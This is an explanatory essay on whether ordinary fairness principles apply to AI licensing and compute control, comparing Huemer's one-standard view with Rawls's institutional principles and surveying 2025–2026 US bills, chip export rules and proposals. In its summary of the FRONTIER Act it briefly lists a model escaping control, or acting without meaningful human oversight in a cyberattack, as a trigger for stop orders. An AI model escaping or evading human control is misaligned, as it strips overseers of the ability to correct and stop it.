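# Do everyday principles of fairness apply to institutions such as AI licensing and compute control?

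## AI licensing and compute control, and the principles used to judge them

AI licensing and compute control are two ways for a government to decide who may build the most powerful artificial intelligence systems. A licensing regime requires people to get official permission before doing something, such as driving. An AI license would apply this requirement to training or releasing a large model. Compute control acts earlier, by restricting who may make, buy, hold or use the chips needed to train and run large AI systems. For example, the United States already requires companies to have a license to sell advanced AI chips to buyers in China.

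Suppose a developer applies for permission to train a large model. She has never harmed anyone, and nobody accuses her of planning to. The licensing agency still refuses, because a model of that size could help a stranger make a biological weapon. If she trains the model anyway, the agency will fine her, and a court may eventually jail her. A private person who stopped her with the same threats would wrong her, even if he sincerely feared the same weapon, and the question is whether the state wrongs her too.

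Philosophers have given three main answers. On the one-standard view, the same basic moral principles govern persons and institutions, so the agency needs the same kind of excuse as the private person would. On the two-standard view, persons and institutions each have basic principles that do not apply directly to the other. Others hold that fairness should carry no weight of its own in policy and only the results of the refusal matter.

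No American agency can currently refuse an AI developer a license to train a model. The closest real case concerned a model's release. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration used export-control law to forbid Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. The legal researcher Bullock (2026) explained in *Congress Should Do Something* that in practice this meant withdrawing the model from the public altogether, and called the result a de facto licensing regime. The suspension of Anthropic's most advanced models lasted nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

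### The terms of the dispute

An institution here means a lasting public system of rules, with offices and penalties, that shapes what many people may do. The tax system is an institution, but a single tax demand or accounting firm is not. An AI oversight regime is an institution that controls who may build or release powerful AI systems, and on what conditions. The June order was a single act under export control, an older institution that Congress had built for other purposes. A person can approve of the system while condemning the act.

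Everyday fairness principles are those that people apply to one another's conduct, such as waiting one's turn or paying one's share of a restaurant bill. Non-coercion is the principle that it is wrong to make people act by force or threat, except in special cases such as defense. It prohibits threatening to burn down a shop unless its owner closes it, but allows wrestling a knife from an attacker. Much of the disagreement over licensing is about how far the exception for defense extends, because restricting a model that might help some unknown person build a weapon next year does not closely resemble either case.

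Desert is the idea that people should receive goods or burdens because of what they did or what they are. For example, a driver who causes a crash deserves a fine. Our developer has caused no comparable harm, so if burdens should depend on conduct, it is hard to see what she did to deserve hers.

A consequentialist sets such questions aside and judges a regime only by how good its results are compared with the alternatives. If refusing her makes the future safer by enough to outweigh the loss of medicines, income and freedom, the refusal is right, and her clean record matters only as evidence of what she is likely to do. Welfarism is a narrower form of consequentialism that counts only effects on people's well-being. If two licensing regimes left every person exactly as well off, but officials in one gave the licenses to their friends, a welfarist would have no reason to prefer the honest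 regime. Another consequentialist might prefer it because they count corruption as a bad result in itself.

A side constraint is a moral limit on what anyone may do, even to bring about a better result. In the standard example, a surgeon may not kill one patient for their organs, even to save five others. If coercion is just one harm to weigh against others, the refusal is justified by proof that it would prevent more harm than it causes. But if non-coercion is a side constraint, someone must also show that the case falls under an exception.

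### What is already law

Some real regimes resemble the imagined agency much more closely than others. For each, it helps to ask who must get permission and from whom, what an official can refuse, and what happens to someone who disobeys.

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, the industry's name for the most capable models, although *United States*, a late 2026 survey by the lawyer Tam, lists several bipartisan federal proposals for audits, testing and shutdown powers. The federal government relies instead on companies' cooperation. In June, President Trump issued an order setting up voluntary reviews (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that also consists largely of voluntary measures, such as letting internal and external auditors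 assess safety (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

Some states have gone further. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. These laws require disclosure but don't require developers to get permission before training a model. The published framework doesn't have to be good, either. Bullock gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with California's law by publishing a sparse, general document.

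The government does grant and refuse licenses for chips. A company that wants to sell advanced AI chips to China applies to the Commerce Department, which decides buyer by buyer. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces how this has gone. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. In November the department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. A seller who knowingly evades the licensing rules commits a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison under the Export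 Control Reform Act of 2018.

This form of compute control applies to buyers abroad, and an American developer needs no license to buy the same chips at home. Congress may soon tighten the foreign controls, as members of both parties want to attach chip provisions to the annual defense bill. One candidate that Lau and colleagues describe, a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of top-tier chips to China, with no option to apply for a license, and would also stop Chinese customers from using such chips remotely.

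### The bills in Congress

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), written by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create the first general federal powers over AI developers. It covers models whose training compute exceeds 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Most of its duties fall only on developers above certain sizes.

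One clause of the bill resembles a licensing rule but only requires registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons. The bill gives the Under Secretary no ground for rejecting a truthful statement, and the developer does not have to wait for approval. A company that fails to file pays $10,000 a day.

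The true licenses in the bill are for auditors. The very largest developers must hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary, which must report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are adequate. Precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This standard is consequentialist, though not quite welfarist, since the bill does not define "benefits". A bad report does not in itself stop a model, but an auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

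The Secretary can then act much as the imagined agency does. He may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model if he finds that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things: help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The Secretary can act before anyone has been harmed. The bill doesn't require him to weigh the model's benefits at this stage, although auditors must do so.

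The procedure has two steps, a provisional order and a final one. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without warning if the danger leaves no time for one. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. A final order requires written findings and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes new findings. Except on constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, and they can set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully disobeys faces up to ten years in prison.

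Unlike a developer who must apply for a license, a developer under this regime may therefore train until an official orders her to stop, and the official must give reasons. Once issued, though, the order is backed by a threat as heavy as any licensing agency's.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By December 1, according to Lau and colleagues, Trahan was reworking the text and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, whereas the July text blocks all new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

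The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing program before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anyone who deployed a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill, which has not become law, sets no score that a model must reach, so it is stricter than registration but looser than a license that an official can deny on the merits.

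### Proposals without a bill

The clearest proposal for AI licensing is the National AI Charter Act, which Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, released on October 1, 2026. Despite its name, it is a framework and not an introduced bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). It is modeled on national bank charters. A company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. Every charter would need fresh approval after ten years. Before releasing a high-risk system, a developer would also have to demonstrate its safety in an isolated government facility and obtain federal approval.

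Under this framework, inspectors could order a running system shut down, executives would certify compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury, and companies would face civil penalties. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so nobody can yet tell who would need a license. Many of the licensing conditions have little to do with dangerous models. For example, companies would have to seat a union representative on the board and could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. Regulators who refused a license on safety grounds could at least appeal to the moral exception for defense, but they would need some other justification for refusing one over the makeup of a board.

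Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, takes the opposite approach. Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and hire outside evaluators, but they would not need anyone's permission. The Commerce Department could not halt a model itself and would have to petition a federal court in Washington. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains why this would be difficult. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Hashim quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who objected that the draft does not also tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The draft also bars every other federal agency from suspending a model.

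Anthropic's (2026) June policy framework, on which the draft was based, had left more options open. It listed several possible designs, including an agency that could forbid further releases until a developer corrected specified violations, and presented enforcement through the courts as one safeguard against overreach. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft on the same grounds in a statement reproduced by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse, but promised to revise the provisions on state law. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the text as an early, private draft.

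Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, published the most restrictive of these plans, a draft international agreement, in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and verify what their owners do with them. The agreement would ban larger runs for everyone, so our developer's good record would make no difference. It would also outlaw research that leads toward superintelligence. The researchers conceded that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and it binds no state. Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is also a proposal without legal force.

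### Justice, authority and effectiveness

Critics and defenders of AI licensing and compute control tend to confuse three questions. The first is whether a regime is just, which depends on how it treats people, and so on whether a developer who is refused permission has grounds for complaint. The second is about authority: who is entitled to decide, and whether the people under a rule have a duty to comply with it. The third is whether the regime is effective, meaning whether it in fact lowers the risk it was set up to lower.

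Bullock's criticism of the June order addresses all three separately. He left open whether halting Fable 5 was wise, which depends on how serious the vulnerability behind the order was. He objected that the government relied on powers of doubtful legality, a point about authority, and that it gave the company no due process, a point about justice. Both objections would stand even if the order had prevented a disaster.

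A statute from Congress would remove the legal doubt but would settle little else. If Congress duly enacted a law that reserved all AI licenses for companies in the home states of committee chairmen, the licensing office would have clear legal authority, but the law would still be unjust. Legal authority also does not guarantee moral authority. A court can rule on whether export-control law covers an AI model, but its ruling cannot establish that anyone has a moral duty to obey. Effectiveness does not guarantee authority either, since engineers who secretly sabotaged only the most dangerous training runs might be highly effective and have no authority.

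Almost all the evidence from chip exports concerns whether the controls are effective. Investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company, of smuggling restricted chips to China, and a loophole let Chinese developers rent such chips instead of buying them. These facts suggest that the licensing system can be evaded, but neither evasion nor perfect enforcement would show whether the system treats the buyers it excludes fairly.

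The argument over Anthropic's draft bill mixes the question of effectiveness more thoroughly with the question of who should hold power. Bullock's complaint that unlicensed auditors would compete to be the least bothersome is about effectiveness. But in the exchanges thezvi collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he also allowed that someone who takes safety seriously might want weaker shutdown powers if they did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. That worry is about who should hold the power, so evidence that auditing works would not relieve it.

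Effectiveness does affect whether a licensing regime is just. The usual justification for force is that it prevents harm, so if the regime does not reduce the risk, that justification fails and the refused developer has a stronger complaint. But effectiveness alone does not make the regime just. Even if the private person who threatened her prevented an attack, most people would still want to know what gave him the right to threaten her.

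## The argument that states answer to the same rules as persons

Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, holds every government to the standard most people would apply to the man who threatened the developer. *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) defends the one-standard view by arguing that the state is justified in using force for some purpose only if a private agent would be too. Huemer is an anarchist, and the second half of the book describes how private companies could replace the police and the courts. A reader can reject that half and still accept the first, which argues against the idea that states have special rights.

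His essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound (2013) begins with a man named Sam, who has several very poor nephews and nieces. Sam works with a charity that helps them, but the charity is short of money. So he demands contributions from his neighbors, and he kidnaps anyone who refuses and locks them in a cage. Almost everyone condemns Sam, including people who think the poor have too little. Yet many of the same people want the government to collect money for the poor and to jail those who won't pay.

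### The argument step by step

Huemer set out the first three steps in *An Introduction to the Problem of Authority* (2025). The fourth step is his conclusion about government in general.

1. It is generally wrong to take people's property, to harm them physically or to threaten to do so, except in special circumstances such as self-defense, the defense of innocent people, or consent.
2. Governments carry out nearly all their laws and policies by these means.
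3. The moral standards that apply to private agents also apply to governments, which have no special right to coerce.
4. Most of what governments do is therefore wrong, because a private agent who did the same would have no excuse.

Few people dispute the first step when it concerns private individuals. The second is easy to check for AI, since the stop orders in the FRONTIER Act, for example, rest on heavy fines and the threat of prison. Most disagreement is about the third step. People who reject it believe that the state has authority, which for Huemer means that the government may rule and that citizens have a duty to obey. This authority is supposed to be content-independent, meaning that, within limits, the government may enforce even a mistaken law, and people should obey it because it is the law.

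The fourth step needs facts that the first three don't supply. The economist Bryan Caplan, who admires the book, complained in Cato Unbound's *What's Missing in The Problem of Political Authority* (2013) that it should have covered the social science on particular policies and then, for each one, whether coercion was highly likely to bring much better results. The first three steps alone show only that an AI license needs an excuse of the kind a private person could give, not whether the license is wrong.

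### Consent, reasonable agreement and votes

If citizens had agreed to obey the government, it would need no other justification for making them obey. Nobody signed a social contract, so defenders of the theory usually reply that people accept the government by living in its territory. Huemer answers that this assumes the state owns the territory or has some other right to make people leave it. A gangster could just as well claim that, by living in their own houses, his victims agreed to pay him protection money.

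Huemer's book lists four conditions for a valid agreement. People need a reasonable way to opt out, and an explicit refusal outweighs any supposed implicit consent. An action counts as agreement only if the person believed they could have avoided the agreement by not taking that action. Each side must also have obligations to the other that depend on the other keeping its part. The supposed contract with the state fails all four. Leaving means giving up one's home, officials ignore refusals, and the law applies to people almost regardless of what they do. Courts have also consistently ruled that people cannot sue the government for failing to protect them.

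Some AI oversight rests on actual consent. Unlike the developer, who has signed nothing, the company heads who signed the September accord with President Trump gave their consent, so Huemer would object only if they did so under threat.

Other philosophers, including John Rawls, appeal to an agreement that people would make under suitable conditions. Hypothetical consent sometimes counts in ordinary life, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient who would surely have agreed. But Huemer holds that it counts only when nobody can ask the person, and only if it fits the person's actual beliefs and values. By that standard it doesn't apply to the developer, who can be asked and refuses.

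The philosopher Kevin Vallier thought that this objection did not apply to the best theories of this kind. In *On the Problematic Political Authority of Property Rights*, his contribution to a 2013 symposium on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he explained that the best theories use the imagined agreement only as evidence of which rules are fair. Huemer replied in *Michael Huemer Responds to Critics, Part 1* that fairness isn't enough. If an employer offers you a job on such good terms that you would be irrational to refuse, and you refuse anyway, the employer still may not force you to take it.

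The job case differs from AI licensing in that someone who turns down a good job mostly harms herself, whereas a developer who rejects fair safety rules may endanger other people. But Huemer can answer that the danger then justifies the force, and that the imagined agreement adds nothing to the justification.

Huemer also denies that a majority vote can make robbery permissible. The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democracy's authority on equality, since everyone has the same say. In a 2025 essay, Huemer answers arguments of this kind with a group of five people, three of whom vote to take money from the other two. Taking the money is still theft, even though everyone had one vote. By the same reasoning, even if a large majority in Congress voted for the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would have no more right to stop a model than a private citizen would in the same circumstances.

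But both groups could have left the money alone. A vote seems to matter more when people have to decide on something, as when five housemates disagree about how to deal with a gas leak. Huemer allows an exception for emergencies, so he would probably say that the leak justifies some use of force whether or not anyone votes.

### The lifeboat

In Huemer's main example of justified force, a lifeboat will sink unless most of the passengers start bailing water. You cannot do it alone, and pleading with the others has no effect, so you draw a gun and order them to bail. Huemer thinks this is regrettable but justified.

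In *About this Issue*, Cato Unbound's collected debate on the book, Caplan quotes the limits Huemer puts on this permission. Your plan for saving the boat must be correct, or at least well justified. The expected benefits of forcing it on the others must be very large, and much larger than the expected harms. You may use only as much force as the plan needs, and none if persuasion would work. You also may not exploit the emergency for other purposes, such as making the passengers pray to Poseidon or give $50 to your friend Sally.

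These conditions separate Huemer from both strict defenders of rights and consequentialists. On a strict theory, as Caplan points out, stealing a dime from everyone on earth would be wrong even if it saved the world. A consequentialist must support coercion as soon as its results are slightly better than those of leaving people alone, whereas Huemer requires them to be much better. His position is close to what philosophers call a threshold view, on which a side constraint holds until the harm to be averted is large enough, though he declines to say exactly how large.

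The passengers haven't attacked anyone and are only refusing to help, so Huemer's exception covers more than self-defense. A clean record would not be enough to protect the developer from coercion. One reader of the 2025 essay objected that this allows too much. If you may threaten innocent passengers, the reader asked, why not force a doctor to perform surgery that you can't afford? Huemer has no exact rule for such cases. In the Cato Unbound debate, he accepted that some government aid to the desperately poor might be justified, but insisted that this would give the state no general right to rule.

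### An AI license under the same conditions

The developer's case resembles the lifeboat only if her model adds to the danger. If the stranger could get the same help with a biological weapon from a model that anyone can download, refusing the developer a license does not reduce the danger. The agency would also be acting on a forecast, whereas the passengers can see the water. But Huemer's test is about expected benefits, so a forecast can be enough if there is good evidence for it.

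Whether the force is necessary depends on how well milder measures work. If published safety plans and outside audits kept the risk low, a license would use more force than necessary. The FRONTIER Act's stop orders are also milder than a license, and they are enough if officials can find the danger in time. But if a model could escape control or be stolen before anyone had tested it, an order might come too late, and the case for requiring permission in advance would be much stronger.

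The plan also has to work. The agency must be able to tell dangerous models from harmless ones, and refusing one developer a license achieves little if a rival abroad trains the same model a month later. Licensing can still be worthwhile if some developers evade it, as some buyers evade the chip controls, but evasion reduces the benefit its supporters can claim.

The requirement that the benefits be much larger than the harms can decide whether a license is granted, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that refusing the developer lowers the chance of an attack that would kill a million people by 1 in 100,000, which saves ten lives in expectation. Suppose also that her model would have helped to discover medicines that saved eight. A consequentialist who counts only lives would refuse the license. Huemer would grant it, since ten is not much larger than eight. If the refusal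 lowered the chance by 1 in 1,000, it would save a thousand lives in expectation and easily meet his requirement, so his answer depends on a probability that nobody can measure well.

The ban on other purposes is easier to apply. The union seat on the board in Representative Jayapal's framework has little or nothing to do with preventing biological attacks, just as Sally's $50 has little or nothing to do with saving the boat. Huemer's test could therefore justify a license's safety conditions without justifying the rest.

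Any real agency would sometimes refuse a harmless model. Another contributor to the symposium, Massimo Renzo, argued that authorities need some leeway to make bad rules, since none of them is infallible. Huemer replied with the example of a farmer who is the only person in his society who knows how to grow food. Everyone depends on him, and he would keep feeding them even if he stole a lollipop from a little girl, but he still has no right to steal it. Likewise, preventing a catastrophe would not give an agency the right to refuse a few harmless models.

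The plan in the lifeboat only has to be well justified, so an official who refuses a model on good evidence can act rightly even if the model later turns out to be safe. This does not excuse an official who knows that a model is harmless and refuses it only because its training compute exceeds a legal threshold.

### Whether states are like giants

Bas van der Vossen, who is sympathetic to Huemer's views, questioned whether judgments about people like Sam carry over to states. In *On the Method of Huemer's The Problem of Political Authority*, he imagined a world that also contains giants, who are exactly like people but much bigger and stronger. A person may step into a neighbor's mild domestic dispute, because the worst likely result is a scuffle. A giant perhaps shouldn't, since he could lose his temper and kill the whole family. But if the giants were also calmer and less biased than people,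 it would make sense to ask them to settle disputes and do whatever coercing is justified. If states resemble the giants, nobody can work out what a state may do from what Sam may do. Van der Vossen was unsure about this argument and noted that it might make the rules for states stricter.

Huemer replied in *Michael Huemer Responds to Critics, Part 2* that he compares the state with every private agent, not only with individuals. It would also be wrong for Exxon or the Catholic Church to extort money for charity. He described his method as a presumption that states face the same constraints as everyone else unless a morally relevant difference explains why they shouldn't. He said that anyone who believes in such a difference has to name it.

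Good judgment might set the giants apart, but Huemer doubted that it would justify much special authority. Some humans, such as professional arbitrators, are also unusually good at settling disputes. Even if only the giants could do this tolerably well, that would not give them the power to create duties simply by telling people what to do. He added that the people who work for the state are in any case normal humans, with the usual biases and tempers.

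Treating the argument as a presumption makes it easier to defend, but it then proves less. It cannot show that AI licensing is wrong until someone has examined the differences between an agency and a private person, some of which are real. An agency might have classified intelligence about weapons, secure laboratories and the power to inspect every company's models, none of which the man who threatens the developer has. Huemer wouldn't say that these advantages exempt the agency from the ordinary rule, but they could help it satisfy the rule, because better information makes a well-justified plan more likely. The one-standard view can therefore permit the agency to do something it forbids the man to do.

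If information and competence are what justify the government in threatening the developer, a private group with as much of both would also be justified in doing so. Most supporters of licensing would dislike that conclusion. Anyone who wants to reserve this power for the government needs another reason, such as the danger of letting several armed groups act on their own judgment.

### Whether the argument also undermines property

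Vallier's main objection was that Huemer's argument against state authority also counts against property, which is coercive too. Suppose Reba acquires some property fairly and trades with John. Their trade gives a third person, Sarah, a duty not to interfere, and Reba and John may use force against her if she does. Sarah never agreed to this duty, and no majority voted for it. Nor can it be justified by saying that she would accept it under ideal conditions, since Huemer has already rejected that kind of argument. If his objections show that states have no authority, they also show that owners have none. Huemer's stateless society depends on owners and the guards they hire, so Vallier concluded that something in the case against the state must be wrong.

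Huemer conceded that none of the theories of authority can justify property. But he argued that ownership does not place one agent above the others. He may stop people from taking his car, and they may stop him from taking theirs. He took property rights for granted because nearly everyone accepts them, though he did not think they are absolute. And if there were no property rights, that still wouldn't give any state authority.

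In *Property and Authority* (2013), Vallier replied that people worry about unequal authority only because they already worry about anyone imposing their judgment on others by force. He concluded that everyone who defends coercion owes a justification, even if no official is involved.

The dispute bears on compute control, which can limit what people do with chips they own. The philosopher Nicole Hassoun pointed out in the Cato Unbound debate that societies have set different limits on ownership. When beavers became scarce in the colonial era, people could still take the meat of a beaver from someone else's land but had to leave the pelt. Today the owner of part of a river may not dump toxic waste in it. A legislature could similarly decide that owning AI chips does not include a right to use them for the largest training runs. The developer would then have a weaker complaint that the state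 had taken something of hers. She could still object to the threat of jail, which is wrong by Huemer's first premise regardless of property rights because it is a threat against her person.

### What changes with large numbers

Sam deals with a few neighbors, while a state governs millions of strangers. The libertarian writer Tom Palmer argued in the Cato Unbound debate that large groups sometimes need a single authority to coordinate them. It doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on as long as everyone uses the same side, and competing enforcers could cause chaos. Drivers would then have a duty to use whichever side the authority picked. Huemer replied that people often coordinate without being forced. Manufacturers use the same keyboard layout and speakers of a language use the same words, because nobody gains by being the exception.

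Unlike a keyboard layout, a rule against training dangerous models would not enforce itself, because companies may gain by breaking it even if they want others to keep it. A company that builds a more powerful model than its rivals may attract customers and investors, even when everyone would be safer if all the companies held back. Hassoun's second reply in Cato Unbound's *Arguments vs. Wisdom in Political Philosophy* (2013) makes the general point that many collective action problems are not coordination problems.

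Huemer's lifeboat example gives him a better answer. Each passenger may prefer to let someone else bail, and Huemer allows force in that case. So he can accept that large numbers of people create problems that Sam's neighbors don't have, while insisting that the solutions must still meet his conditions.

The size of a society also affects whether one person has a duty to comply. Huemer argues that a single citizen's obedience makes no difference to the state's ability to provide its main benefits. Palmer thought this sounded like a defense of free riding. Even if the argument holds for taxes, it is weak for AI, because one sufficiently dangerous model could cause a disaster by itself.

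Hassoun gave another reason for holding states to different rules. If the state sets the limits of property well, individuals can buy and sell without tracing every distant effect. Sam's story doesn't test this idea, because the harm he does is immediate and obvious to everyone. A developer can't easily foresee what thousands of strangers will do with her model, which leaves more for a public rule to settle.

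### Whether officials have better motives

Huemer's claim that the state employs normal humans is factual, and separate from his moral claim that the state is subject to the same standards as everyone else. The moral argument would be unaffected if every official were a saint, since even a saint may not lock up neighbors to fund a charity. Someone who thinks the state has special moral rights can still believe that officials put their own careers first.

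Public choice economics starts from the factual claim that government agencies are groups of individuals with interests of their own. It tries to predict the actual effects of regulation rather than the intended ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this approach to a central AI regulator and warns that regulated companies often shape the rules to suit their business.

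*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) similarly criticizes supporters of AI licensing and auditing for describing the failings of profit-seeking companies but neglecting those of governments, which may lack technical expertise, handle information badly and react too slowly. A common argument against voluntary ethics codes is that executives won't follow a code that goes against their interests. Supporters of regulation who make this argument also need to explain why legislators and regulators would do better.

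Supporters of AI licensing can sometimes defend letting officials decide without claiming that officials are better people, because people with the same motives behave differently in different jobs. An official who owns no shares in a developer gains nothing from a hasty release, while the developer's investors might. He may still reject too many models, because the public will blame him for an attack but not for a medicine that nobody discovered. He may also reject too few if he hopes to work in the industry later. Even if officials and executives have similar motives, that alone does not show which of them would make better decisions about AI.

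Officials' incentives make Huemer's test harder to pass, because the plan has to work when those officials carry it out. The person with the gun in the lifeboat will drown with everyone else if the plan fails. Officials who can stop any large model may have much less at stake, and their power would be useful to people who want to favor a company or punish a critic. A supporter of licensing would need evidence that safeguards such as written findings, time limits and court review would keep most refusals tied to the danger.

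## The argument that institutions need principles of their own

It would be strange to demand written findings, time limits and court review from a person. Someone who refuses to lend a neighbor her car doesn't have to publish her criteria or hear an appeal, and she can lend it to her sister the next day without explaining the difference. A licensing office that behaved this way would be corrupt. Huemer can say that the safeguards keep officials from breaking the ordinary rule against unjustified force. Defenders of the two-standard view say the safeguards come from basic principles for institutions that don't apply directly to persons.

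In his 1993 essay *Institutional Ethics*, the philosopher Marcus Singer asked whether the standards for judging actions and persons, which he called "individual principles", also apply to institutions and practices, perhaps with minor changes. He distinguished institutions from organizations. An organization such as Anthropic can make promises and be judged on whether it keeps them, but an institution such as private ownership of chips cannot.

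Some everyday principles therefore need translating before anyone can apply them to an institution. "Keep your promises" might become a demand that the law not change without notice. But if the translation only restates the old principle, the one-standard view could still be right. The two-standard view requires a basic principle for institutions that is not already contained in the principles for persons. The Harvard philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known argument that such principles exist.

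### Judges and legislators

Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, thought that the two sides in an old quarrel about punishment were answering different questions. Retributivists think punishment is right because wrongdoers deserve it. Utilitarians, who judge everything by its effect on total well-being, think it is right only if it makes society better off in future. Rawls imagined a son who asks his father why J went to jail yesterday. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son asks why people put other people in jail at all, the father talks about protecting good people from bad ones. The first question is the judge's, who looks back at what J did, and the second is the legislator's, who looks ahead to what the law will achieve.

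Both questions also arise about our developer if Congress passes a licensing law and she trains her model without permission. A judge who fines her can cite only the law and her breach of it, but a legislator can explain the law by citing biological weapons. The comparison works less well for an official who refuses her a license before she has broken the law. He isn't punishing her, so he has no offense to look back at, and Rawls's account of the judge gives him no guidance.

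The distinction gave Rawls an answer to an objection from E. F. Carritt. During a wave of cruel crimes, hanging an innocent man might deter the criminals if everyone believed he was guilty, so it seems a utilitarian would have to approve. Rawls asked who would decide on the hanging, and by what authority. He imagined an institution called "telishment", which lets senior judges, together with the police chief and other officials, frame an innocent person if they think it would serve society and a wave of similar crimes is under way. As a permanent institution, this looks terrible even to a utilitarian. Nobody could check officials who worked by deception, and people would have to wonder whether each convict had done anything and whether they themselves would be next. Telishment would also deter crime poorly. Rawls compared it to a system in which prices change at random and buyers learn them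 only after agreeing to buy.

An AI licensing agency could be similarly tempted to refuse a license to one harmless model, on a false finding that it was dangerous, because the refusal might frighten careless developers into taking precautions. But if the law gave officials a standing power to do this, a refusal would no longer be evidence that a model was dangerous, and developers who had spent heavily on safety could not count on that spending to help them get a license. A utilitarian who approves of the single refusal may therefore still have to oppose giving officials the power to make such refusals.

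Rawls thought Carritt's objection rested on a mistaken view of rules, in which they only summarize past decisions and anyone may set one aside when it seems to give the wrong answer. Some rules instead define an activity. A batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole has misunderstood baseball. He can argue that the game would be better with four strikes, but then he is speaking as a reformer, not as a player. Officials likewise have only the discretion that the rules of their office give them, such as a judge's freedom to choose a sentence within limits.

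Rawls and Huemer would therefore disagree about an official who refuses to license a model he knows is harmless because it exceeds the legal compute threshold. Huemer would not accept the law as an excuse. By Rawls's standard, the official cannot waive the threshold, just as an umpire cannot allow a fourth strike, and the developer's complaint is against the legislators who gave him no power to make exceptions. Rawls added that utilitarians would want every practice to include some defense for breaking its rules when following them would have extremely severe consequences, but the loss of one harmless model would rarely qualify.

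The 1955 essay does not establish the two-standard view. The same utilitarian principle ultimately justifies what both the judge and the legislator do, and Rawls's other main example, promising, is a practice between private persons. The treasurer of a protection racket can follow its rules perfectly, and Rawls accepted that citing the rules does not answer someone who asks whether the practice itself is justified. Answering that question requires principles for judging practices.

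### Fair deals and unfair results

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) rejected utilitarianism and proposed principles specifically for the basic structure. The basic structure is his term for a society's main institutions taken together as one system, including its constitution, forms of property and economic organization. He imagined people choosing the principles as equals, without knowing their own talents, wealth or beliefs. He argued that they would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle, which allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off.

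Individuals have other duties in this theory, such as helping people in danger and doing their share in a fair scheme whose benefits they have accepted. They must also support and comply with just institutions. But a bakery owner doesn't have to run her business for the benefit of the worst off, and she may pursue her own aims within the rules. *A Theory of Justice* puts the principles for the basic structure first because they "regulate all further agreements", including which forms of government people may set up. Huemer reasons in the opposite direction, from what individuals may do to what governments may do.

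Rawls later admitted that he hadn't explained well enough why the basic structure should come first. In *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978), he argued that many separate agreements can each be fair but together destroy the conditions that made them fair.

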